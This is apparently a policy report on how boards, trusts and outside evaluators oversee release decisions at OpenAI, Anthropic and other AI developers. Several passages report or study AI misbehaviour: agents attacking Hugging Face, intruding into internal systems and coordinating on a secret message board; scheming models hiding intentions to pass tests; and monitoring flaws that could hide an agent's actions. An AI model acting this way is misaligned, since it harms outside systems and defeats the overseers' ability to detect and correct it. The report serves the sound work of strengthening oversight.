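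Public offerings may change this. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI will probably each need a unit to check their accounts if they don't already have one. Auditors have traditionally focused on finance, and a new unit will probably do the same unless the board tells it otherwise. A director at either company can ask for the first year's audit plan and check whether it covers release decisions. If it doesn't, the board can add them before it appoints the head of audit, and choose someone who can examine them.

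## Giving a board or trust the power and the knowledge to overrule management

A head of audit can show that a chief executive has repeatedly launched models against advice, but only a body above the chief executive can stop the next launch. That body is usually a board of directors or one of its committees. At Anthropic, a trust chooses most of the directors.

### What the overseer needs

To overrule a chief executive, such a body needs

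- the power to stop a release and to dismiss the chief executive
- information that doesn't pass through management
- the expertise to understand that information
- time to study it before the decision
- no financial stake in the outcome
- the ability to survive using its power.

A board that can dismiss the company's leader also needs the power to stop a release. Directors who can only dismiss must decide whether one doubtful model is worth losing the leader over, and they will nearly always let the launch go ahead. The board must also be able to withstand pressure from staff and investors. This requirement is the easiest to overlook because no charter can guarantee it, but the directors' legal powers have little effect if staff and investors can force them to back down within a week.

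### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, so they were free to put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a summary of a paper by critics of this kind of board. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

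Those events are well established, but what the directors knew beforehand is less certain because most of the evidence comes from people who took part. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors that an internal safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

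In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a former director, testified under oath in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also said that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that the board had rushed the process. His testimony is good evidence that he wrote the memo and believed it, but not that its second-hand claims were true.

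A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the review concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's summary added that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that the old board had acted without a full inquiry and without hearing his side. OpenAI published only the summary, and WilmerHale was working for a board that had already reinstated him.

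The two explanations, trust and safety, overlap. If the directors thought Altman had misreported which reviews had taken place, they could no longer oversee safety, even if no particular model worried them. The public evidence doesn't suggest that they were trying to stop a dangerous model.

#### Why the board lost

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it had not prepared anyone to accept the decision. Employees had to judge it from one vague sentence, and many stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, was soon among those calling for Altman's return.

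Toner has said that the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to mobilise against them as soon as he suspected anything. Warning investors or staff would probably have alerted him too. But the directors could have done some of the preparation alone, such as drafting a statement with two or three examples, finding an interim leader who would stay for several months, and deciding what to tell employees about their shares.

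A smaller step might have worked better. If the directors' main worry was false reports of safety approvals, they could have required management to show them the signed approval before releasing any model. That rule probably would not have led 700 people to threaten to resign.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has since given some of its directors this narrower kind of power. When it set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so he would have helped oversee his own launch decisions. The company made the committee independent that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as chair. The other members were a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat on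 the board. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. As part of the change, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Stokel-Walker reports that under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

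Because management drafts the thresholds, it matters that the committee can halt a model that meets them. Suppose a model scores 19 on a test of hacking skill, just under the threshold of 20. The memorandum lets the committee halt the model if its members think the test was too easy to pass, whereas a committee that could only enforce the threshold would have to let it through.

OpenAI can't rewrite the memorandum as easily as a company policy because it is an agreement with a state official, but the attorney general could agree to change it. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure makes a public offering difficult. An overseer should therefore watch for requests to amend the memorandum, especially shortly before an offering.

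#### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation appointed all but one of its own directors to the commercial company's board, according to EIN Presswire. This overlap lets the directors who oversee safety see the business plans, and it makes it harder for the two boards to give management conflicting orders. But the same people may approve a revenue target and then have to decide whether to halt the product it depends on. It helps a little that the company's directors are legally required to ignore investors' interests on questions of safety and security. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks they will still find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

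Kolter, who chairs the SSC, serves only on the Foundation's board and so has no duty to run the business. But the Foundation owns 26% of the company. If halting a release cut the company's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would have $26 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors wouldn't receive that money themselves, but they may well care about what it could fund.

#### Paul Christiano's appointment

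In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He serves on the SSC and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear its discussions without being responsible for profits.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, numbers he called rough and subjective. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Few directors have set such a clear standard for judging their own work. If the SSC's minutes for the next year show that he never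 asked for a delay or a stronger safeguard, either OpenAI will have improved a great deal or the committee will have had less influence than he hoped.

Christiano led work on language model alignment at OpenAI and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He left the trust in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, which tests developers' models. This background gives him rare expertise but also makes recusal important. The Foundation should state whether he still has government duties or holds OpenAI shares from his earlier job, and which matters he will recuse himself from. A decision about OpenAI's dealings with the institute would be an obvious candidate for recusal.

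#### How the committee learns what it needs to know

The SSC's main weakness is probably its access to information. Under the 2024 arrangements, the company's leaders brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, although it also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. If the leaders choose which results to present, the committee could have full power to halt a model but see no reason to do so. A member can ask how many days before a launch the committee receives the raw results, whether it also receives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and any dissent, and how many members must agree to a halt.

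The committee should settle, before it has to act, whether a halt would also stop the company's staff from using the model internally. EIN Presswire describes a power to block any "PBC actions relating to safety and security" (PBC is the public benefit corporation), which is broad enough to cover internal use, but the committee should not leave the point open.

### Anthropic's trust and its prospectus

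Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer than OpenAI. This status legally allows directors to protect the public at shareholders' expense. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. But the status doesn't force directors to use this freedom, and public benefit is much harder to measure than profit.

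Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trust is based on a special class of shares, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by a lawyer who helped design it. Its power over the board grew in stages, and its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19. The company's prospectus describes the division of control as follows.

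| Shareholder | Class of share | What the holder decides |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| Seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | F | Casts 50.1% of general shareholder votes, which also elect the other three directors |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Votes on a few special matters |
| Public investors | A | One vote per share on general matters |
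| Business partners such as Google and Amazon | N | Generally no vote |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so any four can control it. Dario Amodei therefore can't decide a shareholder vote alone, but he needs only three of his co-founders to vote with him.

A good argument for this arrangement is that the founders can ignore investors, who may push a highly valued company to release faster. The founders have also pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which reduces what they would personally lose from a delay. But the pledge may not reduce their motive to avoid one, because a founder who cares about those charities still wants the shares to be worth more.

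Founder control protects the chief executive as well as the mission. The filing lets Anthropic skip some of Nasdaq's independence rules because the trust controls the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. She also chairs the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. She may do both jobs well, but the directors would need somebody else to run any meeting about a complaint against her brother. Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, is the natural choice.

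#### Whether the trustees could stop a release

Suppose the trustees believe that Anthropic is about to release an unsafe model. They have no general vote on releases, so they would have to persuade the directors. If the four directors they elected agreed, they could outvote the other three and order the chief executive to wait. The trustees can't tell them how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company, not the trust. If the four refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, but the model might already be out by then.

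The trustees may not be free to choose all four directors. Sharma (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of the seats has additional approval requirements. If that seat stayed empty because nobody could agree on a candidate, the board would have three directors chosen by the trustees and three chosen mainly by the founders. A vote on a release could then tie, and the launch would probably go ahead. An overseer should find out who has to approve the candidate and what happens while the seat is vacant.

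The prospectus describes how Anthropic reviews releases but is vague about the board's role. The Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Management then decides case by case, and may delay the model, restrict access or withhold it. Sharma writes that a safety and risk committee of the board "helps oversee" this work. KSL lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on a release.

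OpenAI's committee has clearer formal power over a particular model than Anthropic's trust or Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Anthropic's board could close most of the gap with a short resolution letting the safety and risk committee halt any release, internal or public, until the full board meets.

#### Who can change or override the trust

The trustees can lose their power altogether. The paper summarised by EIN Presswire, which appeared before the prospectus became public, describes a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

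This means that Anthropic's staff would have a formal role in a dispute like the one in 2023, when OpenAI's staff helped defeat its board without any legal vote. That could be an advantage, because employees know more about the models than investors do, and those who have given away the most may care most about the mission. But they also work for the founders and hold shares of their own. They would probably side with a popular chief executive against the trustees unless the trustees could show them convincing evidence.

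If the company ignores the trust agreement, enforcement depends in practice mostly on the trustees. The company itself and the founders' entity can also enforce it. Outside shareholders can too, but Sharma reports that they must together hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the offering, a tenth of all the shares would be worth $150 billion. The required stake would be smaller because some shares don't count, but very few investors could reach it. Anyone who first bought shares on November 19, 2026, would also have to wait until November 2027 to sue.

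#### How independent the trustees are

The trustees hold no equity, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Frazier thinks this could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and he calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The trustees now choose their own successors, so the founders' influence may fade, but people tend to pick successors like themselves.

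The trust has more expertise in institutions than in AI. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom the trustees appointed in January 2026, has served on California's Supreme Court and led a foreign policy institute, according to Anthropic (2026). thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members seem well qualified to choose directors and judge whether an executive is being honest with them, but to judge a disputed test result they would need technical help from someone management doesn't control.

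### Whether investors should be able to remove the overseers

The critics behind the kill-switch argument think the overseers on such boards and trusts may do too much, as well as give in to commercial pressure, which is the usual worry. Overseers answer to nobody and lose nothing if the company fails, so they could overreach and harm both the investors and the cause they are supposed to protect.

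The critics' main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". In July 2021, those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states withdrew investments. In 2022, Unilever gave the distributor the permanent right to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. The critics see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the company, strengthened Altman's position, and may have made OpenAI less safe when cautious researchers later left to start rivals.

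The argument is a useful warning about badly planned interventions, but it rests on only two failures, and neither shows that a removable overseer would have done better. A kill switch makes overseers hesitate before reckless decisions, but also before justified ones that would cost investors a lot of money. In 2024, TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel had told worried investors and clients that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. That reassured people who feared losing money, but it would worry someone who wanted the trustees to be able to stop a dangerous launch even if nearly all shareholders objected.

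A reasonable compromise is to let shareholders remove the overseers, but only slowly. If ending the trust took six months and required published reasons, investors could still get rid of trustees who were damaging the company for no good reason, but not in the few days before a launch.

### What a pause would cost

An overseer may also back down because a pause looks unaffordable. Sharma suggests asking the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including computing bills, promises to customers, and executives' pay, before the board approves a launch. The board has no real power to order a delay that the company can't survive.

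A rough calculation from public figures suggests that Anthropic could afford to delay a model for three months. thezvi puts its cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the company paid those commitments evenly over ten years, they would cost about $20 billion every 90 days. Its reserves would cover more than six such periods before salaries and other costs, even if customers paid nothing. Delaying one model also wouldn't stop sales of the existing ones, which helped to bring in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. The real payments probably won't be even, so the company's own figures could look worse. Still, a director who is told that Anthropic can't afford to wait three months should ask to see the calculation. The share price and the lead that a rival might gain are more plausible worries.

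### Founder control at Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

The other large developers have no equivalent of the SSC or the LTBT with power over their leaders. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta through shares with ten votes each. Its directors can advise or resist him, but he can replace them at the next election. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta resisted for years when shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Investors sometimes want a company to be more cautious, and founder control can leave them powerless.

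xAI is part of SpaceX, whose recent public offering concentrated power with Elon Musk. Anthropic's seven founders at least have to persuade one another. A safety committee at Meta or xAI could still be useful for finding problems, but an overseer shouldn't count it as a check on the founder unless the founder has given up the power to dismiss its members.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's chief executive, and both are under the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended years of talks in which DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure. Alphabet can stop a DeepMind release, and it has other income to rely on during a delay. But the commercial pressure to release a model also comes from Alphabet, so while it can check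 a reckless DeepMind executive, it provides little check on a decision it wants itself.

### Can part-time directors judge technical risk?

Many executives would object that a retired general or a drug company's chief executive can't tell whether a model is dangerous. The objection is partly right. Suppose each member of a safety committee spends 30 eight-hour days a year on its work, and the company makes 40 release decisions, as in the earlier audit example. Each member then has six hours per decision, enough to read a summary but not the full test results.

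The best response is to give the committee its own staff. Four technical employees, each working 220 days a year, would add 880 days of work, or 22 days for every decision. At $1 million each, they would cost about as much as Anthropic earned in half an hour in the third quarter. The committee should hire them, pay them and decide whether to dismiss them. They need direct access to raw results and early drafts, and the right to have another team repeat a test. Internal auditors can't do this job because they would later have to review decisions they had helped to make.

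Most people qualified to serve on such a staff have worked for a frontier developer and may want to do so again, and a small team will miss things that hundreds of researchers know. It helps to pay the staff in cash and to bring in outside evaluators on the hardest questions.

With that support, the directors don't need to interpret every test themselves. They can ask whether the safety team and the launch team disagreed, which planned tests nobody ran, and what result would have changed the recommendation. Even without technical training, a careful director can usually tell when an answer avoids the question.

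Experts may still disagree after all this work, as they did over whether Anthropic's models had crossed its threshold for automated research. The directors' lack of technical skill then matters less than it seems, because the remaining question is how much risk to accept on other people's behalf, and engineers have no special authority to answer it.

### Signs of a board that cannot act

An overseer can check for most of these signs by reading minutes and asking a few direct questions:

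- Directors learn of a launch from the press, or on the day it happens.
- The executive who wants the launch writes all the papers about its risks.
- The company promises customers a date before the safety committee has seen the results.
- In several years, the committee has never refused a release, delayed one or attached a condition.
- The directors' only formal weapon is to dismiss the chief executive.
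- Nobody can name the person who would run the company the next morning.
- The chief executive, or a close relative, helps to choose the directors or sets their agenda.
- A seat that would give the independent directors a majority stays empty for months.
- The people whom the board is supposed to restrain can end its powers at short notice.

Some of these have innocent explanations. For example, a committee that has never refused a release may have minutes showing that it asked for changes and got them.

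A board can also rehearse stopping a launch. The lead independent director picks a real launch two weeks away and asks the company secretary to write down how the directors would stop it by Friday: who can call the meeting, how many votes they need, who would tell the engineers, and who can switch off access to the model. If the secretary has to ask the chief executive for the answers, the board has found a weakness it can fix before it needs to use the power.

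## Bringing in outside evaluators and keeping them independent

A safety committee with its own technical staff will still face questions it can't settle, and the public can't see how well it works. Developers therefore also use outside evaluators, organisations that test models or review a company's safety practices. Until recently, these evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began taking on embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

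Most evaluators are small nonprofits, while the developers own the models, records and computers that an evaluation needs. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. Even an expert, honest evaluator can depend on the executives whose decisions it should check.

### Eight terms that decide how independent an evaluator is

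| Term of the agreement | How it can make the evaluator depend on executives | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | An evaluator that wants more work avoids upsetting the people who choose | Independent directors or an outside body choose |
| Who pays | A critical report can cost it the next contract | A sum fixed in advance, or money from elsewhere |
| What it may see | Executives can withhold awkward records and cite security | Everything relevant, apart from categories listed beforehand |
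| Whom it may interview | It hears only from staff whom management has approved | Anyone willing to talk, in private |
| Who sets the questions | Management asks about the model and leaves out its own decisions | The evaluator, within a scope the directors approve |
| Who may redact | Executives can call an embarrassing fact confidential | An independent director settles disputes |
| What it may publish | A report that needs approval may never appear | Its conclusions, and an account of what it couldn't see or print |
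| Who must answer its findings | Executives can thank the evaluator and change nothing | Management replies to the board in writing by a set date |

How the evaluator is selected probably matters most, because selection can influence the evaluator's behaviour without anyone giving an order. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A company that dislikes an evaluator's harsh reports can pick another without explaining why. A director can ask whom else the company considered, and whether it has ever rehired an evaluator after a damaging report.

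The choice of questions can limit an evaluator just as much. An evaluator with full access and freedom to publish might correctly report that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. If the evaluation covered only that question, the evaluator would never learn that the chief executive had promised customers a launch date before the tests began.

Some restrictions are reasonable. Developers fear that evaluators will pass their secrets to rivals, and an evaluator could cause harm by publishing a way around a safeguard. But a company can protect its secrets and still let outsiders describe the restrictions. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

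### What tests of the finished model miss

A test of a finished model shows what that version did in the situations the testers thought of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about other situations from such results. The tests can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check before public release would not have prevented the attack.

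Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should also examine models during training. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want and hides its intentions or abilities from them. A scheming model can pass the final tests if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A version saved earlier in training, called a checkpoint, might be worse at choosing when to misbehave, or its reasoning might be easier to understand. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would be true, but thinks the possibility is reason enough to examine checkpoints.

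The developer's own corrections can also hide a problem. Suppose a model has a dangerous tendency that a test catches 80% of the time. If the developer tests it once, the model has a 20% chance of passing. Now suppose the developer retrains the model after each failure in a way that changes only its surface behaviour, then tests it again, and stops when it passes. If each attempt is independent, the chance of a pass within five attempts is

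1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. Nobody has to intend this. Each correction may look sensible by itself, and an outsider who sees only the last result can't tell it from a pass at the first attempt.

Apollo therefore proposes three depths at which outsiders could examine the training run: testing checkpoints, inspecting the training data, or carrying out a process review. In a process review, the developer documents what it noticed at each point in training, such as a failed test or alarming reasoning, and how it responded. The process review comes closest to examining management, because the evaluator can see whether the company found the cause of a warning or only stopped the warning from appearing.

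Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to gain from persuading developers that they need them. It also concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this repeated correction is acceptable. A log of decisions is still useful without an agreed limit, and Apollo thinks sharing one would pose much less risk to a developer's secrets than sharing its training data.

Apollo's distinction between two kinds of secret can help a director judge an executive's refusal to give evaluators access. Training data is valuable mostly in bulk, so evaluators can read it on the developer's machines, with limits on how much they copy out. A new training method may fit in a few sentences, and computer controls can't protect it once an evaluator knows it. An executive who cites secrecy to withhold bulk data should therefore have to explain why a controlled machine wouldn't protect it.

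### Anthropic's external reviews of its Risk Reports

Anthropic has published rules on who may review its Risk Reports from outside. Under the July version of its policy, the reviewer reads a private version of the report and publishes comments on it. Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. These people must also have no relative, romantic partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and must get approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

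The trustees hold no shares in the company, so their approval is a safeguard against the company choosing a friendly evaluator. But the company still selects the candidates, and the trustees can only reject them. The rule on money is also limited. It is a warning against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend *entirely* on Anthropic and similar companies, so an evaluator that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could arguably pass.

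A full external review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that a report has such gaps, so management can't block that finding on its own. The trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November, which should make full reviews compulsory for reports with such gaps. But it based the declaration on future models, so which models count is still open to dispute.

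Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. The company asks for comments within 30 days and says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. Even then, the reviewers would be commenting on a report that the chief executive and the RSO had already approved.

In practice, the comments can come much later. METR published its review of the August report's section on misaligned AI on October 20 and its review of the section on automated research on November 5. The second review appeared 113 days after July 15, the date of the models it assessed. By then, Anthropic had launched newer models.

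METR has at least seen much of the evidence behind the published text. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the February 2026 report, the reviewers read five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Access to the internal review lets an outsider compare what staff thought with what the executives approved.

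Other reviewers have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, and Reuters reports that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The policy promises full reviewers freedom to publish anything that isn't confidential, so SecureBio's work doesn't seem to count as a full review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

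#### The yearly compliance review

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who chooses the outside reviewer for its yearly procedural review or whether the company will publish the result. The conflict rules above apply only to reviewers of Risk Reports.

Even a review limited to procedure could check some important parts of the chief executive's conduct, such as whether the board and the LTBT approved every Risk Report that needed their consent. The company should let the LTBT choose this reviewer too, since the people who run the procedures would otherwise hire their own reviewer.

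### METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools on a par with its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, under which staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

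Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms protect METR's independence better than the ones Anthropic apparently wanted at first. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

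The exception for architecture could leave METR without details it needs to judge the danger of a change in a model's design. Such a change can make the model's reasoning harder to read, as the dispute over OpenAI's Astra showed. METR should report any case in which the exception prevented it from answering a safety question.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of experience, while six people will struggle to keep up with the documents. He is probably right that METR can't examine everything, but it doesn't have to, provided it chooses what to examine and management can't predict the choice. The larger difference is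 that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and, as far as its announcement shows, could end the arrangement.

Anthropic has also hired Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee if it upset Anthropic's executives.

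Tom's Guide also reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should do no other major business with the developer it examines. Some of the signatories may compete with Accenture for this work, but their argument is still sound. However, Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of any one client, and it can supply many more people than a nonprofit can. Anthropic could use Accenture for tests that another team can repeat, and leave judgements about overall risk to an evaluator that has no partnership with the company.

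It is unclear how Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules apply to Accenture. The rules bar reviewers with conflicts of interest, but the only organisational conflict they specify is a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may not cover embedded evaluators at all. The LTBT could settle this by stating whether it would approve Accenture as a reviewer of a Risk Report.

### OpenAI's first four assessors

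On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the parties' descriptions of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a post on his blog, thezvi. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible.

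METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and can set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

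Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a point in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator has a conflict of interest if the company it evaluates might one day buy it, and that company's directors should know about the conflict.

#### What Apollo may publish

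Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work on the assessment for four months and test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports, including any questions it couldn't assess. Apollo says OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

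OpenAI still has considerable influence, because the confidential information may include the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo could then report that a training method rewarded deception, but readers would have to trust the claim without seeing the evidence. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

Interviews have a stricter rule. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This may work well enough for facts about a model, which Apollo can often test. But only the people in a meeting may know what a chief executive said there. The rule is therefore weakest on the conduct of executives, who could stop publication by not confirming the account.

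#### How far this falls short of Altman's promise

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say OpenAI's programme offers much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow. She said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

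Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms don't meet the promise, although he welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

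This is a reasonable argument for starting small, since a narrow assessment can be more thorough than a broad one, but a weak argument for requiring approval for conversations. An employee with a warning about an executive is unlikely to contact an evaluator if the company will hear about it first. Apollo may not need Slack access to test a checkpoint, but it would need the messages to find out how staff reacted to a bad result and what their managers told them to do.

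The new terms are still better than those of OpenAI's summer pilot, in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the company's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

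### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented outside investigation of a developer so far is the one OpenAI invited after its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of that investigation in unusual detail.

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for running AI models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into its own systems, and its own investigation and planned fixes.

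Within those limits, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a secret message board, and about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and private reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

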